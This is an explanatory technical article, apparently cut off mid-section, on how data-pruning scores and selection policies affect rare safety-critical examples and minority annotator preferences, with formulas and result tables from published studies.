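# How data pruning treats rare safety-critical examples and minority preferences

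## What data pruning is and which examples are at risk

Data pruning means discarding part of a training set and training a machine learning model on the rest. Researchers also call it data selection or coreset selection. A coreset is a small subset meant to represent the whole set. Most methods give each example a score, rank the examples by score, and keep those in some range of the ranking. The score may measure how hard the example is for a model, how closely its text resembles text that someone chose as good, or how far it is from other examples.

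None of these numbers measures how much harm a mistake on the example would do, or whose opinion its label records. So it is unclear how pruning affects two kinds of examples that are often scarce. Safety-critical examples teach behavior whose failure would cause serious harm, such as recognizing a pedestrian at night or refusing to help someone make a poison. Minority preferences are judgments that a smaller part of the annotators, or of the public, holds. Pruning can remove both kinds from a dataset or increase their share of it, depending on the score, which end of the ranking the developer keeps, and how much data is removed.

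### Why developers prune, and at which stages

The most obvious reason to prune data is cost. Common Crawl, a public web archive, holds around 250 billion pages, and most developers cannot afford to train on all of them. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) lists other aims: improving performance, reducing bias and toxicity, and keeping test questions out of the training data.

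Pruning removes the largest share of data in pretraining, when a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran standard filters over one sample of Common Crawl and measured the share of tokens each left. An English-language filter left 28.2%, a filter against repetitive text left 45.3%, and a rule requiring at least two very common English words left 50.4%. A fuller set of such rules, modeled on the RefinedWeb dataset, left 13%. The recipe for another dataset, DCLM-Baseline, left 2.1%. It adds deduplication and a quality classifier, a model that scores text by its resemblance to examples chosen as good. Developers also score text by how it affects the model. For *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a family of small language models, they removed 11.6% of tokens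 as duplicates and then ranked samples by their estimated effect on a set of target capabilities.

Researchers disagree about whether so much text should be removed. Mohri and colleagues found that large enough models, trained for long enough, did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. But their samples ran to 10 billion tokens, and they estimate that for the full pool of 240 trillion, unfiltered data might only overtake filtered data at about 10³⁰ computing operations, far beyond any current training run. They also measured average performance, which changes little when a model gets better or worse on a rare category.

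After pretraining, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant through stages that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups as post-training. In one of these stages, instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers to teach it the format of a conversation and how to follow instructions. The data pools are smaller than in pretraining, but pruning can still remove most of the examples. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selected 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million in one of their main experiments, a keep fraction (the share of the data that survives) of under 6%.

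Preference training works on comparisons. An annotator, human or AI, reads two answers to one prompt and marks the better one; prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer together make a preference pair. Many developers then train a reward model on the pairs, a separate model that takes in an answer and puts out a single number. In the usual form, named after Bradley and Terry, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

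1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Selection at this stage was still immature when Albalak and colleagues surveyed it, partly because developers had not settled what preference training was for.

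### Score, policy, keep fraction

Data pruning works the same way at every stage. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, define a pruning algorithm as a function that takes a dataset and a fraction r and returns a subset containing that fraction of the examples. In score-based pruning, a function g gives each example a score, and the algorithm keeps the fraction r with the lowest scores. Keeping the lowest scores is only a convention, since replacing g with −g would keep the examples that g scores highest.

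Which examples survive pruning depends on both their scores and the selection policy, the rule that turns scores into a kept set. A policy might keep the highest-scoring examples, the lowest, the middle, or a share of each score band. Albalak and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold can damage how well a model learns any characteristic with a long tail of unusual values, and suggest keeping some low-scoring examples at random.

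Ivison and colleagues compared two ways of using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, to choose 10,000 instruction examples from a pool of 200,000. Training on the highest-perplexity examples gave an average score of 34.2 over seven tests, while training on examples from the middle of the range gave 39.4. When they drew the 10,000 from the full 5.8 million, the averages were 30.4 and 38.9. Random selection beat both methods for each pool, with averages of 40.9 and 40.7.

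In theory, whether pruning should keep hard or easy examples depends on how much data is available. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, analyzed a simple linear classifier and ranked examples by margin, roughly the distance from the boundary between the two classes. Examples near the boundary are hard and those far from it are easy. When data is abundant, it is best to keep the hard examples, because the model learns the easy ones anyway. When data is scarce, it is best to keep the easy ones, because a model that lacks the basics gains little from outliers. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch in an image classifier, using a difficulty score called EL2N.

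Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, studies the extreme case of abundant data. For a linear classifier with N input dimensions and far more than N examples, trained on squared error with correct labels and an accurate ranking, the optimal policy keeps only the 2N hardest examples. With 40 dimensions, that means 80 examples, however many the developer started with. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, prove for a similar model that keeping the easy examples is optimal when the ranking is accurate but the labels are poor. A rare example that scores as hard would therefore survive pruning in the first case but not in the second. In both results, "optimal" means lowest average error.

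The same reversal occurs with preference data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) proposes keeping the pairs with the smallest gap between the two answers' rewards, because these are the difficult ones. Other methods discard close pairs as harmful, which *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues against. The choice affects a lot of data, since about half of the pairs in the two datasets examined in the 2026 paper had a rating difference below 1.0.

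### Rarity, stakes and minority status

An example can be rare, high-stakes or a minority preference without being the other two, though people often worry about all three together. Rarity is how infrequently similar examples appear in the data, stakes are the harm an error would cause, and minority status depends on whose judgment the label records. A question about medieval tuning systems is rare, but a wrong answer would do little harm. Stop signs are among the most common objects in driving footage, and missing one can kill someone. A minority preference may concern something as common as whether an answer about politics should take a side.

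An example's score can depend on how rare it is. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows this in a simple case using the Shapley value, which divides the credit for a model's performance among its training examples. If the data falls into separate clusters, and cluster k has n_k members and total usefulness u_k, each member receives u_k / n_k. If two clusters are equally useful but one has 10 examples and the other has 1,000, each example in the small cluster scores a hundred times higher. Keeping the highest-scoring examples therefore preserves the whole small cluster and cuts into the large one, while keeping the lowest-scoring examples removes the small cluster first.

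That formula accounts for the stakes of an error only through u_k, which depends on how the developer measures performance. If the measure weights all errors equally, the score does too. The target-based ranking used for *MobileLLM-R2* has the same limit, since an example ranks higher for showing a refusal of a dangerous request only if the targets include refusals.

Minority status is even harder to recover. The score function in Ayed and Hayou's definition has two inputs, the example and its label, and neither records who gave the label or how many people would agree with it. A score can detect that a label differs from a model's prediction, but it can't distinguish a careless mistake from sincere disagreement. Dohmatob and colleagues also study a rule that keeps an example only if its label matches the one given by an oracle, a trusted judge. This is a sensible way to remove wrong answers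 to mathematics problems, but if the oracle has learned the majority's preferences, the rule would remove examples whose labels reflect a minority's differing preferences.

### Retention and its limits

To find out whether pruning treats a group differently, one needs a rate and something to compare it with. The retention ratio is

(share of the group that survives) / (share of all data that survives).

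If pruning keeps 10% of a dataset but only 50 of the 1,000 examples in some group, the group's ratio is 5% / 10% = 0.5, and its share of the data has halved. The baseline is random pruning, which gives every example the same chance of being kept and so has no bias toward any class or level of difficulty (Moser, Shanbhag et al., 2025, *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature*). Under random pruning, the expected ratio is 1 for every group, whatever its size. A group's loss is systematic if its ratio is further below 1 than chance would explain.

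Ratios in the same dataset can fall above or below 1, depending on the pruning method. Du, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, pruned a hate-speech dataset in which 10% of the items were hateful. LESS, a method that ranks training examples by their estimated influence on validation examples, selected very few hateful items when it kept less than 90% of the data. Selecting "hard-to-learn" examples favored the hateful items.

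A cut that looks moderate when measured in interactions can remove most of the people in a dataset. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025), a study of recommendation data, examines a common rule that drops users with fewer than five recorded interactions. On data from the review site Yelp, the rule kept 58% of the interactions but removed 86% of the users.

A model can do worse on a group even when pruning keeps the group's examples. In the study by Du and colleagues, the hard-to-learn policy favored hateful items, yet on small data budgets the models it produced did no better than a dummy predictor because they had too few ordinary examples to learn from. Ayed and Hayou attribute the general problem, which they find at keep fractions of 30% or less, to a shift in distribution. The kept set no longer resembles the data the model will be used on, so the settings that fit it best may be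 wrong for the original task. A larger starting pool does not fix this.

An average score can hide such damage. Dohmatob and colleagues compare published results on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model trained on 1,000 curated examples scored 56.7% on the whole 2024 test, while one trained on 114,000 less selectively chosen examples scored 50.2%. On the hardest questions, a model trained on a different set of 1,000 examples scored 28.4%, while one trained on a million scored 64.9%. The two comparisons use different training sets, so the contrast between them is loose. Still, a developer who had seen only the first would have had no reason to use more than 1,000 examples.

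In the third outcome, the developer keeps the example but overwrites its label. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers and 70 prefer A. A reward model fitted to all 100 judgments learns a 70% chance that people prefer A. If pruning removes 15 of the 30 dissenting judgments, the figure rises to 70 out of 85, or 82%. If the developer instead replaces every label with the majority's, it rises to 100%. The retention ratio doesn't show this loss, because all 100 records are still in the dataset and the ratio is exactly 1.

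### How small categories disappear

Random pruning can remove every example of a small category by chance. At a 10% keep fraction, it drops each example with probability 0.9, so it drops all members of a 10-example category with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For a 50-example category, the probability is about 0.5%. If a pruning score halves the category's retention to 5%, the probabilities of total loss rise to about 60% and 8%. The table also includes a 1% keep fraction, which is close to that of the harshest pretraining filters.

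| Category size | Keep 10%, random | Keep 10%, ratio 0.5 | Keep 1%, random | Keep 1%, ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | 35% | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| 50 examples | 0.5% | 8% | 61% | 78% |

A biased score raises the risk to the 50-example category most, in relative terms, at the milder cut, where the increase is about fifteenfold. At 1%, most of the loss comes from the depth of the cut, so random pruning would help little. A developer who needs such a category has to protect it explicitly, for instance with a quota.

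The same arithmetic limits what an audit can show. If a 10-example category vanishes at a 10% keep fraction, that is weak evidence against the score, because random pruning would remove the whole category about a third of the time. Even 2 survivors out of 50, which is 0.4 times the expected number, is weak evidence, since random pruning leaves 2 or fewer about 11% of the time. With 1,000 examples, 50 survivors instead of the expected 100 is more than five standard deviations below the mean, too far to plausibly be chance. Auditors therefore need to pool small categories with similar ones before they can call the loss systematic.

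These figures assume that each example is kept or dropped independently. That assumption is often false when examples are pruned by score, because similar examples get similar scores. In the extreme case, all ten members of a category have the same score and are kept or dropped together. If such a category has a 10% chance of being kept, its average retention is the same as under random pruning, but its chance of disappearing is 90% instead of 35%.

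## Difficulty and uncertainty scores

Difficulty and uncertainty scores rank examples by how well a model handles them. The developer trains a preliminary model on the whole dataset, often only briefly, and uses the model's predictions to score every example. Most research on these scores concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of K classes. For an input x, a classifier outputs K probabilities p_1, …, p_K that sum to 1. The label y is a list of K numbers, with 1 for the labeled class and 0 for every other class.

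### Five scores and their formulas

Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Each example contributes a gradient to a step: the direction in which the loss on that example changes fastest, and how fast it changes. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define the GraNd score (short for "gradient normed") as the expected length of this gradient:

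GraNd(x, y) = E ‖∇_w ℓ(p(x), y)‖

Here w stands for the parameters, ℓ for the loss, and E for an average over training runs that start from different random parameters. The justification for the score is that removing one example from a training step shifts the rate of change of the loss on any other example by at most a constant times the length of the removed example's gradient. An example with a low score therefore matters little at that point in training. A high score doesn't guarantee that an example matters, because large gradients from different examples can cancel out.

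EL2N ("error L2-norm") is a cheaper stand-in, the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label:

EL2N(x, y) = E ‖p(x) − y‖ = E √( Σ_k (p_k − y_k)² )

For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, p − y equals the gradient with respect to the model's raw outputs. GraNd and EL2N therefore nearly agree when the parameters affect each output about equally strongly and in unrelated ways. Paul and colleagues found that this holds after a few epochs (passes through the data), and that EL2N worked better for pruning. Using scores averaged over ten runs, they discarded half of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, without losing accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they could discard a quarter and lose at most about 1% accuracy. In an earlier version of the paper, they also reported that GraNd worked before any training, but that result came from a software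 bug and they withdrew it in the corrected version.

Prediction entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H(x) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Entropy is 0 when the model puts all the probability on one class and ln K when it spreads the probability evenly across K classes. Unlike EL2N, entropy ignores the label. Suppose a model sorts photographs into pedestrians, cyclists and road signs, and all three photographs below are labelled "pedestrian".

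| Photograph | Predicted probabilities (pedestrian, cyclist, sign) | EL2N | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on a sunny pavement | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Blurred figure far away | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.08 |
| Person pushing a bicycle at night | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 1.24 | 0.52 |

For the easy photograph, EL2N is √(0.05² + 0.03² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.06. For the person with the bicycle, it is √(0.90² + 0.85² + 0.05²) ≈ 1.24, the highest of the three and close to the maximum of √2 ≈ 1.41. Entropy ranks the blurred figure first and the bicycle second, because the model is fairly confident in its wrong answer for the bicycle.

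The other two scores follow an example through training. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count forgetting events, in which the model classifies an example correctly after one update and incorrectly after the next:

F(x, y) = number of updates t with acc_t = 1 and acc_(t+1) = 0

where acc_t is 1 if the model gets the example right after update t, and 0 otherwise. They call an example unforgettable if the model learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again. The raw count has a trap, though. An example that the model never gets right also has zero forgetting events. Toneva and colleagues do not class such examples as unforgettable, but a developer who ranked by the count alone would discard them together with the easiest data.

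Dynamic uncertainty, which He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty*, introduced, measures how much the probability of the labeled class moves during training. Write q_k for that probability after epoch k. In the notation of *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025), slightly simplified, the uncertainty over a window of J epochs is the standard deviation

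U_k = √( Σ_{j=0}^{J−1} (q_{k+j} − q̄_k)² / (J − 1) )

where q̄_k is the average of q over the window. The score is the average of U_k over all windows, and the selection policy keeps the highest scores. If q runs 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 over three epochs, U is 0.2. If it runs 0.98, 0.99, 0.98, U is about 0.006, and the policy discards the example as already learned. But a sequence of 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 also gives 0.006. The policy therefore treats an example that the model fails to learn in the same way as one it finds trivial. On average accuracy this does no visible harm at moderate depth: He and colleagues discarded 25% of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without loss.

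### Why rare examples and wrong labels score alike

A model's error falls quickly on common kinds of input because many examples push its parameters the same way. When a kind has only one or two examples, the model at first predicts whatever suits the nearest common kind, and its error on them stays large until it has learned each label individually.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theory of when such one-by-one learning is worthwhile. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for instance, contains many species, photographed from many angles. A few subpopulations are common and a long tail of them are rare, so a dataset of n examples will contain some subpopulations exactly once. Feldman calls these lone examples singletons, and defines how far a model memorizes the label of example i as

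mem(i) = P(the model is right on i after training on all the data) − P(it is right on i after training on all the data except i)

A value near 1 means that nothing else in the dataset would have taught the model that label.

Memorizing a singleton is useful if its subpopulation has a frequency of about 1/n, because about one in every n new cases will then come from that subpopulation. It is almost useless if the subpopulation is far rarer. A single example is not enough to tell which is true, so a model can only benefit from the useful singletons by memorizing the useless ones too.

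Feldman bounds the error that results from not fitting singletons, the training examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation. A learning algorithm's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus τ₁ times the expected number of singletons it gets wrong, where τ₁ is, in effect, the expected frequency of a subpopulation given that it appeared exactly once. Suppose there are n = 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n and about 17% of the examples are singletons. The optimal error in this setting is about 15%, and an algorithm that does not fit the singletons does about 7 percentage points worse.

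Pruning followed by training is also a learning algorithm, so the bound applies to it. A model can rarely label a singleton correctly if pruning has removed it and nothing else in the data indicates its label. However, the bound doesn't account for how serious an error is. Feldman's subpopulations also may not match the categories people would name, so a safety category may span several subpopulations or make up only part of one.

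Later evidence broadly supports the theory. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites confirming experiments on images and language but reports that it is unclear how far the theoretical conditions apply to typical datasets. The benefit of memorization may also extend beyond the memorized cases, because it can help a model handle new combinations of rare features, according to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025). If so, discarding a rare example can also reduce accuracy outside its own subpopulation.

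A wrong label produces the same large error as a rare example. If someone labels an ordinary photograph of a cat "dog", the model learns from thousands of other cats to predict "cat", and the example's EL2N approaches the maximum. This mistake can be detected by comparing the photograph with the other cats, but a singleton has no similar examples to check its label against. Feldman proves that memorizing a singleton is still worthwhile as long as the observed label is the one most likely to be correct, though the benefit shrinks as the label becomes less reliable. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, concludes that mislabeled examples and useful examples of rare subpopulations are statistically indistinguishable during training.

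Developers nevertheless have a reason to discard the highest-scoring examples. Paul and colleagues found that removing a small number of examples with the highest EL2N scores improved accuracy, and that the gain was larger when some labels were corrupted. The gain is an average, so it doesn't show how many correctly labeled but rare examples were removed along with the mislabeled ones.

Disagreement between annotators also produces high scores. With two classes, EL2N simplifies to √2 × (1 − q), where q is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. In the previous section's comparison, 70 of 100 annotators prefer answer A. If a model has learned to predict 70%, each record of the majority view scores √2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.42, and each dissenting record scores √2 × 0.7 ≈ 0.99. A developer who keeps only the 70 easiest records is left with unanimous support for A, while keeping only the 30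 hardest leaves unanimous support for B. A careless click on B would also score 0.99. Entropy is 0.61 for all 100 records because it depends on the question and not on the answer given, so it doesn't favor either side's records.

### What happens to whole classes

If some classes are harder than others, a single cutoff for the whole dataset will remove more of one class than of another. Sorscher and colleagues measured class balance on ImageNet by picking two classes at random, dividing the number of images in the smaller by the number in the larger, and averaging over pairs. Random pruning preserved this balance, but every score they tried lowered it as they pruned more, whether they kept the hard examples or the easy ones. This happened because nearly all images in some classes scored low, while nearly all images in others scored high.

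They responded by requiring each class to keep at least half the images it would have if all classes were pruned equally. Pruning without this minimum gave worse results. In a further test, they kept 80% of ImageNet, using EL2N, a memorization score or a distance-based score, and compared accuracy in each class with that of a model trained on the full dataset. The differences were small, with a very slight loss in the classes that were already weakest. Both the minimum and pruning only 20% of the data may have helped keep that loss small.

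Rare classes are not always hard. In *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024), discarding the 20% of examples ranked easiest removed almost all the sexist ones.

In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) made the first systematic comparison of how pruning methods affect individual classes. They tested EL2N, GraNd, forgetting counts, dynamic uncertainty, a method that picks examples to cover the data evenly, and random pruning. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes), each with a different standard image classifier. They recorded average accuracy, accuracy on the worst class, the gap between the best and worst classes, and the standard deviation across classes.

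Dynamic uncertainty was arguably the best method by average accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it did very badly on all three measures of class differences. At a keep fraction of 10% on CIFAR-100, it removed every image of some classes, whereas random pruning would have left about 50 of the 500 images in each. Vysogorets and colleagues found that, at low keep fractions, the method cut most heavily into classes on which a model trained on all the data did poorly. That fits the formula, since the labeled class's probability barely changes if the model never learns the example. A model trained on no images of several classes can still have a good average accuracy, because those classes are a small part of the test set and it would have done poorly on them anyway.

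The other methods did less harm, and in some settings they helped. The table gives average accuracy, then worst-class accuracy, in percent. Without pruning, the figures are 70.0 and 35.8 for CIFAR-100, and 61.6 and 17.8 for TinyImageNet.

| Dataset and method | Keep 80% | Keep 50% | Keep 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, random | 68.2 / 33.0 | 64.8 / 30.1 | 59.1 / 24.7 |
| CIFAR-100, GraNd | 69.3 / 39.0 | 58.5 / 31.7 | 40.4 / 12.3 |
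| CIFAR-100, forgetting | 69.4 / 33.3 | 65.2 / 34.0 | 56.1 / 26.3 |
| TinyImageNet, random | 59.7 / 17.3 | 53.6 / 10.0 | 47.8 / 8.7 |
| TinyImageNet, GraNd | 60.0 / 15.8 | 48.7 / 12.4 | 30.4 / 1.0 |
| TinyImageNet, forgetting | 60.2 / 15.2 | 48.1 / 9.5 | 25.9 / 1.0 |

According to Vysogorets and colleagues, an earlier study, *Classification Bias on a Data Diet* by Pote and colleagues (2023), found that pruning with EL2N improved accuracy on weak classes compared with the full dataset when 80–90% of the data remained. The table partly supports this. At a keep fraction of 80%, GraNd, the score that EL2N approximates, raised worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 35.8 to 39.0 but lowered it on TinyImageNet from 17.8 to 15.8. Neither change is large. Vysogorets and colleagues set aside half of each test set for other purposes, which leaves about 50 test images per class on CIFAR-100, so three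 points amount to one or two images in each of three runs. The losses at a keep fraction of 30% are much too big to explain in this way.

Keeping the hard examples usually keeps more of the hard classes, but those classes may gain less than their larger share would suggest. Vysogorets and colleagues show why with a toy model. Two equally common classes lie along a line, a compact one centered at −1 and a more spread-out one centered at 1, and the classifier is a threshold between them. The threshold with the fewest total errors misclassifies 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the spread-out class. If a developer discards the easiest examples, those within a short distance of their class's center, the compact class loses more, so the harder class makes up a larger share of what is left. But all the discarded examples were on the correct side of any reasonable threshold, so each such threshold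 makes as many errors on the kept data as before, and the best one does not move. The harder class ends up with a retention ratio above 1 and the same error rate. Their method, DRoP, does move the threshold, because it sets a quota for each class and prunes at random within it.

### Minority groups inside a class

Pruning can remove a minority within a class even when the class keeps its share of the data. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang et al., 2025) studies this with datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually goes with the label. In Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A model can score well by classifying the background, but it will then fail on waterbirds over land, a group with only 56 of the roughly 4,800 training images. Worst-group accuracy reveals this failure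 because it is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst.

The study covers ten datasets. Eight contain images: colored digits, Waterbirds, three versions of a set of city and country cars, cats and dogs indoors and outdoors (MetaShift), objects in various surroundings, and celebrity portraits sorted by hair color (CelebA), where blond hair correlates with being female. The other two contain text. In CivilComments, mentions of groups such as women, Muslims or Black people correlate with the label "toxic", and in MultiNLI, words such as "no" correlate with one of three possible relations between two sentences.

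Dharmasiri and colleagues used five scores. EL2N, prediction entropy and forgetting counts require training a model for the task. The other two use embeddings, the lists of numbers an already trained model uses to represent examples, and measure an example's distance to the nearest of several cluster centers or to the center of its class. The five selection policies kept the examples with the highest scores, those with the lowest, those nearest the median, a random draw from each of 50 score bands (stratified selection), or a random subset of all the data. For comparison, they added a random selection with equal numbers from every group as far as the data allowed, which requires group labels that developers normally lack. They also balanced the classes in every kept set, so the results show how pruning affects minorities separately from any loss of whole classes.

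The scores that depend on training can pick out the minority examples that break the correlation. EL2N and entropy ranked these examples well above chance on all five datasets in the main analysis. Forgetting counts were clearly better than chance on Waterbirds, with an average precision (a measure of how consistently a ranking places the minority examples near the top) of 23.9%, against 4.7% for a random ranking. On MetaShift, the difference was only 35.9% against 30.4%. The embedding scores were close to chance on the more realistic datasets. For distance to the class center, average precision was 5.2% against 5.0% on one set of cars and 37.3% against 38.2% on CivilComments.

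Because EL2N carries this information, the choice of policy changes the makeup of the kept set. Dharmasiri and colleagues measured the correlation as the highest ratio of a feature's frequency within a class to its frequency in the whole dataset. This ratio was 1.92 in a random 10% of the car data, 1.54 in the hardest 10% by EL2N, and 2.0 in the easiest 10%. With the cluster-distance score, it stayed at 1.92 or 1.93 under every policy. The researchers conclude that embedding scores are less likely to worsen a bias by accident.

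The table shows worst-group accuracy for five of the datasets at a keep fraction of 40%, with EL2N as the score.

| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Stratified | Median | Easiest | Random, balanced by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 73.1 | 50.5 | 30.2 | 83.3 |
| MetaShift | 73.8 | 78.5 | 63.1 | 66.5 | 58.6 | 78.5 |
| CelebA | 58.9 | 38.3 | 47.8 | 68.9 | 79.0 | 71.1 |
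| CivilComments | 77.4 | 63.0 | 51.7 | 63.9 | 43.2 | 72.0 |
| MultiNLI | 60.5 | 46.0 | 65.6 | 61.8 | 46.0 | 57.6 |

On Waterbirds, a model trained on the hardest examples does 44 points better on its worst group than one trained on the easiest, though average accuracy differs by less than 3 points (98.0 against 95.2). Across all ten datasets, keeping the hardest examples beat random pruning on six, tied on one and lost on three, while keeping the easiest lost on nine. So for images with a misleading background, which make up much of this collection, EL2N pruning that keeps hard examples tends to protect the minority. The three losses were on CelebA and both text datasets. With only two text datasets this may be coincidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying the image results to language models.

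On CelebA the order is reversed, with worst-group accuracies of 79.0 when keeping the easiest examples, 58.9 with random pruning and 38.3 when keeping the hardest. The comparison with random pruning is less reliable than that with the hardest examples. At keep fractions of 5, 10, 40 and 60%, random pruning gave worst-group accuracies of 47.2, 75.6, 58.9 and 73.3, and there is no reason why adding data should lower accuracy that much between 10% and 40%. Random pruning also beat keeping the easiest examples at 10% and 60%, whereas keeping the easiest beat keeping the hardest at all four fractions. On CivilComments, keeping either the easiest or the hardest examples did worse than random pruning at both 40% and 60%.

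Results for the embedding scores complicate the advice to prefer them. On Waterbirds at 40%, the cluster-distance score gave worst-group accuracies of 50.9 for the farthest examples, 69.2 for those near the median and 37.1 for the nearest, compared with 58.2 for random pruning. The spread was similar at 10%, from 23.9 to 55.9, even though the correlation in the kept sets varied only from 1.89 to 2.00. Worst-group accuracy evidently depends on which members of a group are kept, as well as how many. A developer who checked only the group proportions would have judged these sets nearly equivalent.

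### Why the hardest examples fail in small sets

Keeping the hardest examples beats random pruning only when enough of the data is kept, and how much is enough differs between datasets. On Waterbirds, with 10% of the data kept, its worst-group accuracy was 68.5, against 40.5 for random pruning, but at 5% it was 31.9 against 44.7. On MetaShift, it was ahead at 40% but far behind at 10%, with 11.4 against 58.5.

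One explanation is poor coverage. Paul and colleagues saw a similar sharp drop on CIFAR and suggested that a set of only high-error examples probably leaves out entire subpopulations that appear in the test set. The model then fits a few very difficult cases without having learned the ordinary ones. Ayed and Hayou try to correct the resulting distribution shift by filling part of the data budget with random examples. In one demonstration with a simple classifier, they selected 90% of the kept set by GraNd score and the other 10% at random. They do not claim that this reliably beats random pruning.

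Wrong labels are another cause, and their effect grows as the kept set shrinks. Suppose 2% of a dataset's labels are wrong, all of them among the hardest 5% of examples. If a developer keeps the hardest 40% of examples, 5% of the kept labels are wrong. If the developer keeps only the hardest 5%, 40% of the kept labels are wrong.

Some of the results that Dharmasiri and colleagues report look like an extreme version of this. On CivilComments, which has two classes, a model trained on the hardest 10% of the comments had an average accuracy of 10.0%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. It had learned something close to the opposite of the task. With two classes, an EL2N score above about 0.71 means that the preliminary model gave the recorded label a lower probability than the alternative. If that model got around a tenth of the comments wrong, the hardest tenth would consist almost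 entirely of comments whose labels contradict the general pattern, whether through error, ambiguity or an unusual annotator. A new model trained only on these comments would learn the contradictions as the rule. Training on the hardest 10% of MultiNLI, which has three classes, also led to accuracy below chance, at 19.5%.

Keeping the easiest examples avoids the collapse in average accuracy but still harms minority groups. On Waterbirds at 5%, it gave an average accuracy of 94.8%, close to random pruning's 95.3%. Its worst-group accuracy was 24.8%, compared with 44.7% for random pruning.

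Dharmasiri and colleagues ran a control on Waterbirds and one of the car datasets to separate the effect of the group mix from that of example difficulty. They fixed the number of examples from each group, which kept the strength of the correlation identical, and varied only how they chose within the groups: at random, the hardest by EL2N, or the easiest. In the small sets, choosing the hardest examples led to lower worst-group accuracy than either alternative. Choosing the hardest examples therefore fails even when it keeps plenty of minority examples, because it picks the least typical ones, from which the model learns little about the rest of their group.

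Randomly chosen members of a small group can be very effective. Random selection balanced across groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.0 on Waterbirds with 5% of the data, while plain random pruning reached only 67.3 with 60%. At 5%, the kept set has about 240 images, or 60 for each of the four groups, and the smallest group has 56, almost enough to fill its share. At larger sizes, all 56 are already in use and the other groups outnumber them, so worst-group accuracy drops to 83.3 at a keep fraction of 40% and 77.6 at 60%. On CivilComments and MultiNLI, however, balanced selection at 40% did slightly worse than plain random pruning.

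A developer without group labels can try alternatives to keeping only the hardest examples. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested three: dropping the top 3% of EL2N scores before keeping the next hardest, stratified selection, and keeping examples near the median. All three restored some of the spurious correlation, but they improved worst-group accuracy where keeping the hardest examples had made it collapse, such as on Waterbirds with 5% of the data kept. With 10% kept, the hardest examples still worked, and selecting near the median instead cut worst-group accuracy from 68.5% to 47.2%. Dropping the top 3% is also risky for very small groups. On Waterbirds it discards about 144 images, more than twice the size of the smallest group.

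## Perplexity and other measures of surprise in text

Ordinary text has no class labels for a language model to get wrong, but each token serves as the label for the tokens before it. Developers can therefore score a text by how badly a model predicts it. The usual score is perplexity. For a text of N tokens t_1, …, t_N, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ_j ln P(t_j | t_1, …, t_(j−1)) )

where P is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The part inside the outer brackets is the average loss per token, in units called nats. An average of 2.3 nats gives a perplexity of e^2.3 ≈ 10, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. An average of 3.9 nats gives e^3.9 ≈ 49.

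Two invented sentences show how the selection policy matters. Suppose a reference model (the model that scores the text) gives a perplexity of 10 to the stock refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and 49 to the hazard report "The descaler met the bleach tablets and gas filled the houseboat." Suppose also that these values lie at the 20th and 90th percentiles of the dataset, and that the developer keeps half of it.

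| Range kept | Percentiles | Stock refusal | Hazard report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–50 | Kept | Discarded |
| Middle | 25–75 | Discarded | Discarded |
| High | 50–100 | Discarded | Kept |

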